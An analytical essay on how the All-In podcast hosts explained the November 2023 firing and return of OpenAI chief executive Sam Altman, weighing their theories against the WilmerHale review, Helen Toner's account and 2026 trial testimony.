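# The All-In Podcast on the November 2023 OpenAI board crisis

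## The podcast, OpenAI's board and the five days of the crisis

All-In is an American podcast about business, technology and politics, hosted by the technology investors Jason Calacanis, Chamath Palihapitiya, David Sacks and David Friedberg. On 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI, the company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, and five days later it agreed to take him back. The hosts discussed the crisis in episode 155, *In conversation with Tucker Carlson, plus OpenAI chaos explained*, after an interview with Carlson, a conservative broadcaster. To judge their comments, readers need to know the hosts' ties to the people involved, how unusual OpenAI's board was, and how little anyone outside the company could have known by then.

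### The hosts and their interests

The four hosts began the show in March 2020, early in the pandemic, recording from their homes. They informally discuss the week's news, with Calacanis as moderator and sometimes a guest. The show's first audience was founders and investors. In 2022 the hosts added a yearly ticketed conference, the All-In Summit.

Two of the four hosts knew people on opposite sides of the OpenAI dispute. Palihapitiya, who founded the investment firm Social Capital, had worked at Facebook with Adam D'Angelo, one of the directors who fired Altman. Calacanis, an early-stage start-up investor, was exchanging text messages with Altman. Sacks is a former PayPal executive and a partner at the venture firm Craft Ventures. Friedberg runs The Production Board, a holding company for food, agriculture and life sciences, and his business was probably the least connected to the dispute.

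Elon Musk, a prominent friend of the podcast, had both a history with OpenAI and a commercial reason to want it weaker. He spoke at the podcast's summits in 2022 and 2023, and a Slate headline in January 2023 called the hosts his "inner circle". Musk had helped to found OpenAI and left its board in February 2018. Fortune (2023) gives the official reason as a conflict with Tesla's own AI work, and adds that some reports attributed his departure to a power struggle. By late 2023 he had started a competitor, xAI.

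The hosts' trade matters as well. Venture investors normally put money into companies whose directors answer to shareholders. OpenAI's directors did not.

### How OpenAI worked in 2023

Altman, Musk and others set up OpenAI as a charity in December 2015. By 2019, its leaders had decided they needed billions of dollars for computing and staff, more than donors were likely to give. OpenAI (2019) announced a hybrid it called a "capped-profit" company, which could take money from investors but was controlled by the charity.

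By 2023 OpenAI's corporate structure had several layers, as TechRepublic's *How OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters* explains. The charity, OpenAI, Inc., was at the top, with its board of directors (the nonprofit board). It wholly owned a management company, OpenAI GP LLC, through which it controlled the business below. A holding company pooled the interests of the charity, employees and investors, and owned most of OpenAI Global, LLC, the capped-profit company. Microsoft held a minority economic interest in OpenAI Global. It had pledged $1 billion in 2019 and later invested about $10 billion more, partly as computing credits, but it had no seat on the board.

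The cap limited first-round investors' returns to 100 times their investment, so $1 million could return no more than $100 million. Anything above that belonged to the charity. OpenAI expected to set lower multiples in later rounds.

Whom the directors served mattered more in November 2023. The company's first legal duty was to the aims of its charter, and every investor and employee signed a document accepting that this duty came first, "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake". Only a minority of directors could hold a stake in the company, and they could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Not For Private Gain, a campaign against OpenAI's later restructuring, points out that state attorneys general could enforce the leaders' duty to the charitable purpose; investors had no comparable claim.

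The board also had the power to decide when OpenAI had reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the company defined as a system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. Microsoft's licences covered only pre-AGI technology, according to OpenAI's own description, quoted in Fortune (2024). A majority of the directors could therefore, at least on paper, have cut off OpenAI's largest investor from what might be the company's most valuable technology. OpenAI gave up the capped-profit model in October 2025, when the business became a public benefit corporation under a renamed foundation, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*.

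### Effective altruism and the collapse of FTX

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement of people who try to do the most good they can with their donations or careers, using evidence and reasoning to work out how. *Lessons of Effective Altruism*, a scholarly review of books on the subject, traces one of the movement's beginnings to Oxford, where two philosophy graduate students, William MacAskill and Toby Ord, began researching the cost-effectiveness of charities. Much of the movement's work concerns global poverty and farm animals. Some members give priority to preventing catastrophes that could kill everyone or cripple civilisation, and they count advanced AI among the most likely causes. A large share of the movement's money came from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz set up with the charity analyst Holden Karnofsky.

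The movement's most famous adherent was Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, who had promised to give a fortune away. FTX collapsed in November 2022. The Harvard Crimson's *What is Going On With Effective Altruism?* recalls a later interview in which he dismissed the talk of ethics as a "dumb game" played for approval. A jury convicted him of fraud in early November 2023, about two weeks before OpenAI's board acted. The scandal also damaged the movement's reputation. On 28 November 2023, Amy Labenz, an organiser in the movement, published a defence of it called "EA is good, actually", which The Nonlinear Library turned into audio. She opens by admitting that the year had been tough, with the press piling on. Calling a director an effective altruist that month was therefore an easy way to discredit them.

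### The six directors

Three of the six directors worked at OpenAI: Altman, the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and the president Greg Brockman, who chaired the board. The other three, who were independent and held no equity, were the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner, and D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora.

Reid Hoffman, Shivon Zilis and Will Hurd all left the board in 2023, reducing it from nine directors to six. The bylaws let a simple majority remove a director in writing, without warning or a formal meeting, so the departures lowered the number of votes needed from five to four. Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner provided those four votes.

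Toner has written about her own membership of the EA movement. She came across it as a student in Melbourne, and in old comments on its online forum, posted under the name Helen, she mentions organising its Melbourne group and helping to run its Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants. Her *Effective Altruism is a Question (not an ideology)* (2014) argued that EA, unlike feminism or libertarianism, has no set of beliefs that a person must hold to belong. The post became well known enough to draw a rebuttal, *Effective altruism is an ideology, not just a question*. In *Leaning into EA disillusionment* (2022), she called herself "quasi-disillusioned", still willing to engage with the movement but at a greater distance than before.

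Her jobs also connected her to the movement. She worked for GiveWell, a charity evaluator that Karnofsky co-founded, and then advised on AI policy at Open Philanthropy. After nine months in Beijing studying Chinese and China's AI industry, she joined Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology in January 2019 as director of strategy. Open Philanthropy had funded the centre's creation with a grant of $55 million over five years. This funding is weaker evidence of Toner's own views than her forum posts, since plenty of people work at institutions whose donors they disagree with.

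None of this was hidden from OpenAI. Karnofsky invited her to take his place on the board. When OpenAI (2021) announced the appointment, it mentioned her time at Open Philanthropy, and Altman praised her "emphasis on safety".

McCauley had been a director since at least March 2019. She was also an adjunct senior management scientist at the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute. Her documented tie to EA was her directorship of Effective Ventures, a charity that housed several of the movement's main organisations, including the Centre for Effective Altruism and the careers adviser 80,000 Hours. The British company register, in Companies House's *Effective Ventures Foundation (UK)*, lists her as a director from 1 July 2021 to 14 March 2024, a period that includes the crisis. MacAskill was also a director until September 2023. According to *Upcoming changes to the EV US and EV UK leadership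 teams*, she had wanted to step down about a year earlier but stayed to see the charity through the aftermath of FTX.

The press had already commented on these connections before the firing. OpenAI had told the news site VentureBeat that "None of our board members are effective altruists." Gizmodo's *‘Magic Intelligence in the Sky’* mocked the denial, citing McCauley's seat at Effective Ventures and a 2020 forum post by Toner. The mockery was partly fair, since the denial is hard to reconcile with McCauley's position, though it can be defended for Toner, who had publicly stepped back. But Gizmodo overreached in writing that "most" of the directors had such ties, since it gave details only for these two and hinted at ties for Altman. It also described EA as getting rich to give the money away, which is one strategy within the movement and had little to do with either woman's career.

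Two votes were not enough to remove Altman, and Sutskever and D'Angelo had no comparable record in the movement. The closest either came was D'Angelo's seat on the board of Asana, Moskovitz's software company. Fear of AI did not divide the board neatly either, since Sutskever, D'Angelo and Altman had all signed a one-sentence statement in May 2023 that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

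### From the firing to the return

Around noon California time on Friday 17 November, Altman learned on a video call that the board had fired him. He was in Las Vegas for the Grand Prix. In that day's announcement (OpenAI, 2023), the board wrote that a review had found Altman "not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which hindered its ability to do its job. It gave no example and did not cite a dispute about safety. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. The board also removed Brockman as chairman but expected him to stay at the company. He resigned within hours, and three senior researchers followed. Microsoft had received almost no notice. At a staff meeting, Sutskever defended the decision and denied that it was a hostile takeover. An internal memo that reached the news site Axios ruled out "malfeasance".

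By Saturday the board was negotiating. Fortune (2023) relayed a report from The Verge that the directors had agreed in principle to resign and restore Altman, then wavered and let a 5 p.m. deadline pass. Investors were meanwhile planning a pressure campaign. Both investors and staff had money at stake. The investment firm Thrive Capital was about to lead a tender offer, buying existing shares from employees at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the firing put the sale in doubt.

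On Sunday Altman and Brockman came to OpenAI's offices for talks, with Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, as mediator. Murati and other executives wanted a new board, but the directors looked for a new chief executive. Two candidates from other technology companies reportedly turned them down, and Dario Amodei, who ran the rival laboratory Anthropic, declined to discuss a possible merger of the two companies. Late that night the directors appointed Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming site Twitch, as the second interim chief executive in three days. Shear wrote that the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety, and promised an investigation.

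Nadella answered by offering Altman and Brockman a new AI research team inside Microsoft. The offer exposed the weak point in OpenAI's design, which was that the directors had full legal control of the company but could not stop its employees, its most important asset, from leaving. Microsoft was now ready to hire them. On Monday 20 November employees published a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned, and 745 of about 770 eventually signed it. One of them was Sutskever, who had voted for the firing three days earlier and now publicly apologised for his part in the board's actions.

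The letter is good evidence that the board had lost the employees' support, but much weaker evidence about Altman's candour. Employees had not seen whatever the directors had seen, and they may have signed partly out of loyalty, anger at the lack of an explanation, or interest in the share sale.

The two sides reached a deal late on Tuesday 21 November, California time, for Altman to return as chief executive, as DW's *Sam Altman returns as OpenAI CEO* (2023) reported. TechCentral's *This is the new OpenAI board* (2023) listed the three members of the initial new board: Bret Taylor, former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, as chair; Larry Summers, the former US treasury secretary; and D'Angelo. Of the four directors who had voted to fire Altman, only D'Angelo stayed, while Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their seats. Altman and Brockman did not regain their seats,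 and Altman accepted an investigation into his conduct.

Other explanations had begun to circulate by then. The New York Times reported on 21 November that Altman had complained to Toner about a paper she co-wrote that October, which criticised OpenAI's product launches and was more favourable to Anthropic's caution. The next day Reuters linked the firing to Q*, an OpenAI research project on mathematical reasoning that staff had reportedly warned the board about. The Wall Street Journal reported unease inside the company about effective altruism, some of it about Toner.

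OpenAI made Altman's return official on 29 November, as Metz (2023) reported for Bloomberg in *Sam Altman is officially reinstated as OpenAI’s CEO*. The announcement, *Sam Altman returns as CEO, OpenAI has a new initial board*, consisted of two messages to staff, one from Altman and one from Taylor. Murati went back to her old job, and Microsoft gained a non-voting observer on the board. Altman said he had "zero ill will" towards Sutskever, thanked Toner and McCauley for their work on the settlement, and praised Shear's dedication to AI safety. He also wrote that OpenAI had not lost a single employee. Neither he nor Taylor explained why the old board had fired him, but Taylor promised a review overseen by an independent committee of the new board.

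## What the hosts said in November and December 2023

All-In took a week off during the crisis, so the hosts first commented on Calacanis's other podcast and on X. They talked mostly about Altman's outside deals, OpenAI's odd structure and the money at risk. In episode 155, all four hosts gave a fuller account, in which they spread the blame fairly widely and said there may have been a scare over an AI breakthrough.

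### The week off the air

Calacanis was the first host to comment. Within hours of the firing, he streamed *Sam Altman fired from OpenAI, chaos ensues!* (2023), an emergency episode of his other show, This Week in Startups, live on YouTube and X. His guest was Sunny Madra, who ran the AI company Definitive Intelligence. Calacanis disclosed that he knew Altman socially and that both had been scouts for the venture firm Sequoia. He refused to discuss rumours about Altman's personal conduct.

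With almost no facts to go on, Calacanis and Madra listed what Altman might have failed to tell the board. OpenAI might have misused training data, played down a security breach or had an awkward issue over who owned shares. Calacanis's favourite theory was conflicts of interest. Altman had backed several technology companies, was reportedly discussing an AI device with the designer Jony Ive, and ran a company whose software thousands of start-ups wanted to use. Calacanis said he knew for a fact that OpenAI had given many start-ups preferential access. He didn't think this was scandalous, and quoted a Silicon Valley saying, "no conflict, no interest". Still, his first explanation attributed the crisis at least as much to Altman's conduct as to the board's.

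Calacanis gave odds of 70% for a conflict of interest, 20% for a security cover-up and 10% for something else. Then Madra read out a post by the journalist Kara Swisher, whose sources described a dispute over OpenAI's turn towards profit and over the pace of development, which some thought too risky. Calacanis changed his odds to 50% for what he called the "Franken structure", the combination of a charity and a business, and 30% for conflicts and deal-making. Madra went to 90% for the structure. Neither gave separate odds for a dispute over safety, though Swisher's post had described one. Earlier they had dismissed an anonymous Reddit comment, which alleged that Altman ignored engineers' safety concerns, as "cap", slang for a lie.

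Calacanis named Toner and McCauley that night, but only when he read out the list of directors and their jobs. He assumed that Sutskever would have backed Altman, so the votes must have come from the three outside directors. D'Angelo's vote puzzled him, and he said he didn't know how the other two had joined the board. No one mentioned effective altruism during the hour. Even Sam Bankman-Fried came up only as an example of a founder without a proper board, alongside Elizabeth Holmes of the blood-testing company Theranos, whose directors were elderly generals.

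The next episode, This Week in Startups' *OpenAI Chaos Continues with Sunny Madra and David Sacks* (2023), came out as OpenAI's employees were threatening to leave. Its main subject was the damage, although on the first night Calacanis had thought that losing Altman would probably do little harm in the short to medium term because the big deals were done. The episode's published summary compares the firing to Apple's removal of Steve Jobs and to the Theranos scandal, and mentions the situation of employees whose visas depended on their jobs. The three men also discussed how the board could have handled the firing better, Altman's lack of normal financial incentives, and why founders should not "innovate on corporate structure". The summary and time stamps don't mention effective altruism, Toner or McCauley, but they may omit much of the hour-long conversation.

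Palihapitiya also blamed the structure. In a 20 November post on X titled "A Short History of OpenAI", which LatestLY reported, he wrote that the company's "convoluted structure" had produced conflicting motives and incentives. He also suggested that Sutskever might have acted because Altman was "pushing to commercialize too quickly". This explanation is somewhat sympathetic to the board, because directors with a charitable mission could reasonably worry about that.

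All Things AI's *OpenAI in meltdown* reported that Sacks had proposed on X converting the nonprofit to a C-corp, an ordinary American company with shareholders, and giving Musk shares for "putting in the first $40M+". Musk, a friend of Sacks, had given that money to a charity, so the plan would have turned his donation into a stake in one of the world's most valuable start-ups. Musk replied more cautiously that, given the risk and power of advanced AI, the board should explain why it had felt the need for such drastic action.

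Neither outlet quoted Palihapitiya or Sacks as blaming effective altruists, although that explanation was already available in the press. Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem* reported Toner's and McCauley's work in the movement during the crisis. On 20 November, Roberts (2023) drew a parallel between the falls of Sam Altman and Sam Bankman-Fried in *OpenAI's crackup is another black eye for effective altruism*.

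### Episode 155, host by host

The hosts recorded episode 155 the day after OpenAI made Altman's return official. They spent more than an hour and a half with Carlson before turning to OpenAI, and Sacks wondered whether that story was stale. *All-In Podcast E155*, a transcript by the software company Fireflies, mislabels most of Sacks's remarks after Carlson's exit as Carlson's, but the other hosts' replies make clear who is speaking.

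Palihapitiya said the employees realised that the company's value would "disintegrate" without its business leaders, which would endanger the tender offer for their shares, so they acted in their own best interest. He thought this was the obvious and logical thing to do and didn't mean it as a criticism. He predicted that the $86 billion valuation would hold and the sale would go through.

Palihapitiya's other concern was the directors' legal exposure. He had told friends on the board, whom he did not name, to hire excellent lawyers and make sure they had very good insurance against personal liability. He gave an example from Facebook, where he and Mark Zuckerberg had signed a transfer of intellectual property to an Irish subsidiary. Six or seven years later, long after he had left, the IRS argued that Facebook had undervalued the assets. OpenAI's charity might face similar questions about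 taxes that an ordinary company would have paid.

He also worried about the power to decide when OpenAI had reached AGI. That decision could cut into the commercial business, and he expected the directors to be at the centre of a lawsuit over it. *E155*, a machine-made list of the episode's predictions, puts this as "when that's litigated, not if". Calacanis had made a cruder version of the liability point on the night of the firing, when he imagined lawyers scaring the outside directors into turning on Altman.

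Calacanis then put some of the rumours to Friedberg. He asked whether OpenAI had made a breakthrough towards superintelligence that Altman hid from the board, and whether its new system could break encryption, as anonymous posts on the message board 4chan suggested. Two weeks earlier, Calacanis had said that a hidden discovery would make a great movie but that he didn't believe it. Friedberg let Sacks answer.

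Sacks said the "best theory" was the one Reuters had reported, that a letter had warned the board about Q* a few days before the firing. Language models had been poor at mathematics because they predicted the next word without reasoning about numbers. Q* could reportedly reason accurately, though so far only at the level of a schoolchild, and more computing power might take it much further. Sacks linked this to reports that Altman had been in the Middle East raising billions for a company to make specialised AI chips. He considered Q* a major step towards AGI because mathematical reasoning underlies physics, chemistry and cryptography. In his account, the board was already worried about Altman's many outside projects when it, and "specifically Ilya" (Sutskever), had a moment of panic.

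The theory is coherent, but Sacks didn't show that anyone had panicked. He inferred it from the timing of the letter and the fundraising. A few days before the episode, Platformer's *The OpenAI saga isn't over just yet* had reported that the board never received a letter about Q*, which would mean the central event in his theory never happened.

Sacks's account of how Altman came back was better supported, because much of that had happened in public. He said Altman ran "a textbook counter coup operation". He described the heart emojis and declarations of love that employees posted as the velvet glove, and the staff petition and Microsoft's readiness to hire them as the iron fist. He noted, as Palihapitiya had, that many early employees were about to make a lot of money. He concluded that the board could never fire Altman again and that Altman would therefore have "total control", though he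 admitted he had thought Altman already had it.

Friedberg said less than the others. His main point was that the employees had set a precedent by threatening to leave together and so overturning a board's decision. He also thought the affair was far from over, with "a lot of investigators" digging into the backstory. Palihapitiya agreed that the details would leak out. Calacanis expected Altman on the show in the coming weeks.

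### Whom they blamed

The hosts treated some of the four directors who had fired Altman more favorably than others. They spoke well of D'Angelo, Palihapitiya's former colleague. They gave Sutskever the largest role in the story and probably the most respect. Sacks didn't think Sutskever was motivated by money. He thought Sutskever had acted out of alarm, then changed sides to keep OpenAI together when he saw that the firing was destroying it.

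Nobody named the other two directors, Toner and McCauley. When Calacanis remarked that this was "not a professional board", Sacks described "the two others, who were from nonprofits" as "just not very familiar", apparently with decisions of this kind. This complaint about inexperience was a little unfair to McCauley, whom OpenAI described as a technology entrepreneur, and it doesn't explain why D'Angelo, an experienced chief executive, voted the same way.

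The hosts never mentioned effective altruism in the discussion. They talked about the need for AI companies to explain the values and principles they invoke, and Sacks warned about political agendas on nonprofit boards. A listener who had followed the news could have taken that as a reference to the movement, but a writer who quotes episode 155 as an attack on effective altruists would be adding a connection that Sacks didn't make.

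### Sacks's argument against nonprofit control

Sacks also drew a general lesson from the firing, roughly as follows:

1. Either the board had good cause to fire Altman or it had none.
2. If it had cause, it hid it. If it had none, it shouldn't have fired him. The board was incompetent in both cases, and no "smoking gun" had come out against Altman.
3. Taking away the profit motive doesn't make directors neutral. It leaves them with political agendas instead.
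4. A nonprofit structure therefore can't solve alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act as people intend.

The first two steps leave out the possibility that the directors had a reason they couldn't safely publish. Calacanis had raised this on the night of the firing, when he said that a board that lists an executive's bad acts invites lawsuits, so it may choose neutral words. But I don't think this clears the board of the charge of incompetence.

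Caution may explain why the directors said so little in public, but they also failed to convince their own staff and seem to have had no plan for the reaction. This is evidence of poor preparation, and their silence is much weaker evidence that they had no case.

The third step is plausible but incomplete. Directors who don't answer to shareholders still have beliefs and loyalties, and nobody can vote them out for acting on them. But profit is also an interest, and OpenAI's founders had set up the nonprofit board because they feared how a powerful technology might be used for profit. Sacks would need to show that the directors' other motives were worse, and the firing alone isn't enough evidence of that.

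One failed firing is weak evidence for the fourth step, and the tender offer may even be evidence against it. On Palihapitiya's account, from the same conversation, the employees forced the board to give in because their shares were at stake. OpenAI had kept the profit motive out of most of the boardroom but given it to the staff, who then defeated the board. Some observers at the time found that alarming. Mollman (2023), in *OpenAI investors’ race to reinstate Sam Altman makes tech expert Gary Marcus*, reported that Marcus, an AI researcher and critic of the industry, was dismayed at the prospect of investors overpowering the board. The programmer Simon Willison (2023), in *I’m on the Newsroom Robots podcast, with thoughts on the OpenAI board*, said that the staff's threat to go and build the same technology at Microsoft weakened the idea of them as independents keeping AI out of corporate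 hands.

Sacks could answer that this helps his case. A leading AI company needs scarce researchers and enormous computing power, it has to offer shares to get them, and shareholders will resist a board that puts their money at risk. This argument is better than the one about political agendas, and it supports the conclusion that a charity will struggle to control a company whose staff and investors stand to make fortunes. But it doesn't show that a board answering to shareholders would be better at stopping a dangerous project. No board could solve the technical side of alignment, and the nonprofit could at most decide who had the power to stop the work.

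Despite the talk of incompetence, Calacanis conceded that the firing may have been the right decision for the nonprofit, even if it was terrible for the business. The law gives him some support. According to the law firm Foley (2024), Delaware judges nonprofit directors by largely the same standards as company directors, but OpenAI's structure and public promises may have complicated the question of where their loyalty lay. The company had told investors that its charter came first, so a director who believed that Altman was endangering the mission could have voted against him knowing that investors would lose heavily. But the directors also had to be able to enforce their decision, and if Sacks was right about Altman's new control, they left the mission less protected than before.

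### Khosla's article

Vinod Khosla, a venture investor and co-founder of Sun Microsystems, blamed effective altruism in *OpenAI's Board Set Back the Promise of Artificial Intelligence*, which he wrote for The Information after the first weekend of the crisis. He argued that the directors' "religion of 'effective altruism'" and its misapplication could have delayed enormous benefits from AI, such as free doctors for everyone and nearly free tutors for every child. The article's subheading blamed misplaced concern about existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control.

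Khosla didn't name Toner in this passage, but he mocked her Georgetown job title as the sort of fancy title that gives people a false sense that they understand how start-ups innovate. He and Sacks had this complaint in common, along with a strong preference for founders over outside directors. Khosla also had a direct financial interest, which the article disclosed when he described himself as OpenAI's first venture investor.

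His evidence did not support attributing the belief to the board members as a group, because only Toner and McCauley had documented ties to the movement and the firing needed four votes. He also treated the belief as the cause of the decision, although the board had cited only concerns about Altman's candour in its announcement.

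## How the hosts' explanation compares with later evidence

In the two and a half years after episode 155, OpenAI published the results of its investigation, Altman came on the podcast, and most of the people involved in the firing gave their own accounts, some under oath. This evidence largely supports the hosts' complaint that the directors handled the firing badly. It contradicts Sacks's theory of a panic over Q*, and it suggests that the directors had a stronger case against Altman than the hosts assumed.

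### The WilmerHale review

OpenAI's new board hired the law firm WilmerHale on 8 December 2023, a week after the episode came out. The lawyers interviewed dozens of witnesses, including former directors and executives, and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of their findings but not the report. The lawyers attributed the firing to a breakdown of trust between the old board and Altman. They concluded that the board had not acted because it thought OpenAI's products were unsafe or insecure, or that the company was developing them too fast. Nor had it acted over the company's finances or over anything OpenAI had told its investors, customers and partners.

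If the finding is right that the board did not act out of concern about safety or pace, several of the hosts' explanations were wrong. These include alarm at a breakthrough in Q* and Palihapitiya's suggestion that Sutskever worried Altman was commercialising too quickly. The finding also counts against Khosla, who had blamed the directors' fear of AI.

The hosts were more accurate about the board's competence. WilmerHale found that the directors had rushed the decision without giving key stakeholders notice, making a full inquiry or letting Altman answer their concerns. They had expected the firing to ease management problems and didn't foresee that it would destabilise the company. But the firm also concluded that the announcement of 17 November, which complained about Altman's candour, accurately gave the board's reasons. Taylor told reporters that the review had found the old board acted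 in good faith, according to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024).

WilmerHale found that the directors had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". Conduct can justify a dismissal without requiring one, and the summary leaves open whether Altman had misled anyone. Taylor and Summers, who chaired the committee overseeing the review, had joined the board under the deal that brought Altman back. Without the full report, outsiders can't tell how well the evidence supports the summary.

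### Altman on All-In

Calacanis had expected Altman on the show within weeks of episode 155, but Altman didn't appear until 10 May 2024, two months after the review ended. According to a transcript of *In conversation with Sam Altman*, the hosts turned to the firing about 52 minutes in, introducing it as "the gossip part". One of them asked whether somebody had stabbed Altman in the back and whether OpenAI had found AGI.

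Altman answered neither question and described the five days instead. He received a text the night before the board dismissed him on a call. After the call he spent a few hours in a "fugue state" in his hotel room, flew home, and by evening was fairly happy with the idea of doing AGI research somewhere else. The next morning he spoke to a couple of directors about coming back.

The hosts then put their own explanation to Altman. One asked what percentage of the affair was due to "these nonprofit board members". Altman replied that all of it was, since OpenAI only had a nonprofit board. Asked whether there had been a culture clash between directors with only nonprofit experience and those with start-up experience, he began to say that there had always been culture clashes, then broke off and defended the directors' motives. He said that not all of them were his favourite people, but that he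 respected how seriously they took AGI and its safety and had "never once doubted their integrity". He strongly disagreed with their decisions and didn't think they knew how to balance everything OpenAI had to get right.

Altman's remark was generous toward the people who had fired him. It is some evidence that the directors had no hidden agenda, since he knew them well and had good reason to resent them. But he risked little by saying it, because he had already been reinstated and it suited OpenAI to treat the dispute as over.

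The most useful question came a few minutes later, when a host listed Altman's outside deals, including the device project with Jony Ive and the reported chip venture, and asked whether the nonprofit directors simply hadn't trusted him. Altman replied that any device or chip company would belong to OpenAI, not to him. He said he wished he had taken equity, because people found it hard to believe he didn't want more money. He never said whether the directors had distrusted him, and the hosts didn't press him. In about ten minutes on the subject, they didn't ask about the board's charge that he had not been candid, WilmerHale's findings, or his dispute with Toner over her research paper.

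After Altman left, Calacanis said the hosts hadn't raised Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI because Altman would only have said "no comment". He added that the show doesn't give guests the questions in advance or let them edit the transcript. Neither point explains why the hosts ignored the review, which was public. They were also friendly with Altman, and the interview ended with an invitation to rejoin their poker game.

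In the recap, Sacks seems to have said that there "clearly was some sort of culture clash" between the nonprofit people and the start-up people, and that the hosts didn't really know more than that. (The transcript doesn't label speakers, but Calacanis had just asked him the question.) But Altman hadn't confirmed the clash, and WilmerHale's public summary had already given a different account. The theory also fits the votes poorly, because Sutskever and D'Angelo came from technology companies.

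### Toner, McCauley and the new board's reply

Toner gave her fullest account on the podcast The TED AI Show, 18 days after Altman's interview. Her central charge was that for years Altman had withheld information from the board, misrepresented what was happening at the company and sometimes lied outright (Fortune, 2024).

She gave several examples. The directors learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter. Altman hadn't told them that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invested in other companies, even though he presented himself as a director with no financial interest in OpenAI. He also gave them inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, so they couldn't judge how well these were working. Transformer reported that she also said executives had come to the board and accused Altman of "psychological abuse". She said that he could always explain away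 a single incident, but that all four directors eventually concluded they couldn't believe what he told them.

The ChatGPT example got the most attention but is probably the weakest, because OpenAI launched ChatGPT as a modest research preview, using a model that had been available for more than eight months. Even Mowshowitz, who is sympathetic to the old board, wrote in *OpenAI Helen Toner speaks* that this failure would not have been a big deal by itself.

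The Startup Fund is a better example because its ownership is documented. Reuters reported in April 2024 that OpenAI had restructured the $175 million fund to remove Altman's ownership, according to All-In Predictions' *In conversation with Tucker Carlson, plus OpenAI chaos explained* (2025), a website's machine-made scoring of episode 155. Legal ownership doesn't prove that Altman profited, and OpenAI had maintained that he had no financial interest, but a board should know that its CEO owns such a fund. Calacanis's first guess on the night of the firing, an undisclosed conflict of interest, was therefore closer to Toner's account than the theory the hosts settled on two weeks later. The restructuring was public by the time Altman came on All-In, but nobody asked about the fund when questioning him about his firing.

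Toner and McCauley also wrote an article for The Economist that month. They accused Altman of resisting board oversight and fostering a "toxic culture of lying", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI board refutes allegations against CEO Sam Altman by former board members*. They concluded that AI companies can't reliably govern themselves under the pressure of profit, and that governments need to regulate them. Sacks had drawn nearly the opposite lesson from the same failure, blaming it on giving power to people without a profit motive. The staff revolt fits Toner and McCauley's reading better, since a share sale was at stake. But their article doesn't show that the nonprofit board was a sound design, and on that narrower point they were closer to Sacks.

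Taylor and Summers answered in the same magazine. They rejected the two women's account of events, cited WilmerHale's finding on safety, and wrote that in six months of nearly daily contact they had found Altman "highly forthcoming". Kachwala (2024) reported in *OpenAI responds to warnings of self governance by former board members* that OpenAI's board did agree that AI needs effective regulation.

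The reply does not rebut most of Toner's specific charges. Mowshowitz pointed out that she had accused Altman of misleading the board, not of misleading investors or selling a dangerous product. Misleading the board was not on the list of concerns that WilmerHale ruled out. Altman's openness with the new directors is also weak evidence of how he had treated the old ones, since he knew the old board had fired him. But a reader commenting on Mowshowitz's essay argued that proven lies to a board would normally require removal, so WilmerHale had presumably found none. That inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because lawyers can disagree about what requires removal, and the old board never held a full inquiry that might have settled the facts.

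It is unclear whether the hosts ever discussed Toner's account or the Economist exchange on the show. They talked about OpenAI again in June 2024, but the subject was its plans to become a for-profit company.

### Sutskever's memo and the Musk trial

Much of the later evidence came from Musk's 2024 lawsuit, in which he accused OpenAI, Altman, Brockman and Microsoft of betraying the charity's mission. Before the trial, Musk's lawyers questioned Sutskever under oath about a 52-page memo he wrote for the board in 2023. On the first page, Sutskever accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying", undermining his executives and setting them against one another.

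In the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, Sutskever confirmed that this had been his view. He had already discussed it with D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley, and either D'Angelo or all three had asked him to collect screenshots. He sent the memo only to those three directors. According to Marketing AI Institute, Sutskever testified that if Altman had found out about the discussions, Altman "would just find a way to make them disappear". This fear helps explain why the directors acted so suddenly and gave Altman no hearing, although it doesn't excuse their failure to plan for the days afterwards.

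Later testimony is strong evidence against Sacks's theory that the firing came from a moment of panic, with Sutskever at its centre. At the trial in Oakland in spring 2026, Sutskever testified that he had been considering his concerns about Altman's leadership for about a year before the firing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. He may have misremembered the length of time, but his 52-page memo, which included screenshots, would have taken time to prepare.

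Toner testified by video that Sutskever approaching her was a starting point for the decision to remove Altman (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). She said there was "no single cause" and described a pattern involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. Sutskever said he later backed Altman's return to keep the company from being destroyed, which is the motive Sacks had guessed.

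Murati supplied some of the most specific evidence. She was concerned that Altman would tell one person one thing and another the opposite, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). She also testified that he had told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety board. Harrison Dupré (2026) recounted in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting* that Murati said "no" when asked whether he was telling the truth. This account resembles Toner's complaint about inaccurate safety information, though Murati was describing what Altman told her, not what he told the directors.

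Altman denied the charge of dishonesty, testifying that he "was not trying to deceive the board" and speaking of "misunderstandings", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. The jury rejected Musk's suit (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*), but the suit was about OpenAI's treatment of its charitable mission, so the verdict doesn't show whether the board was right to fire Altman.

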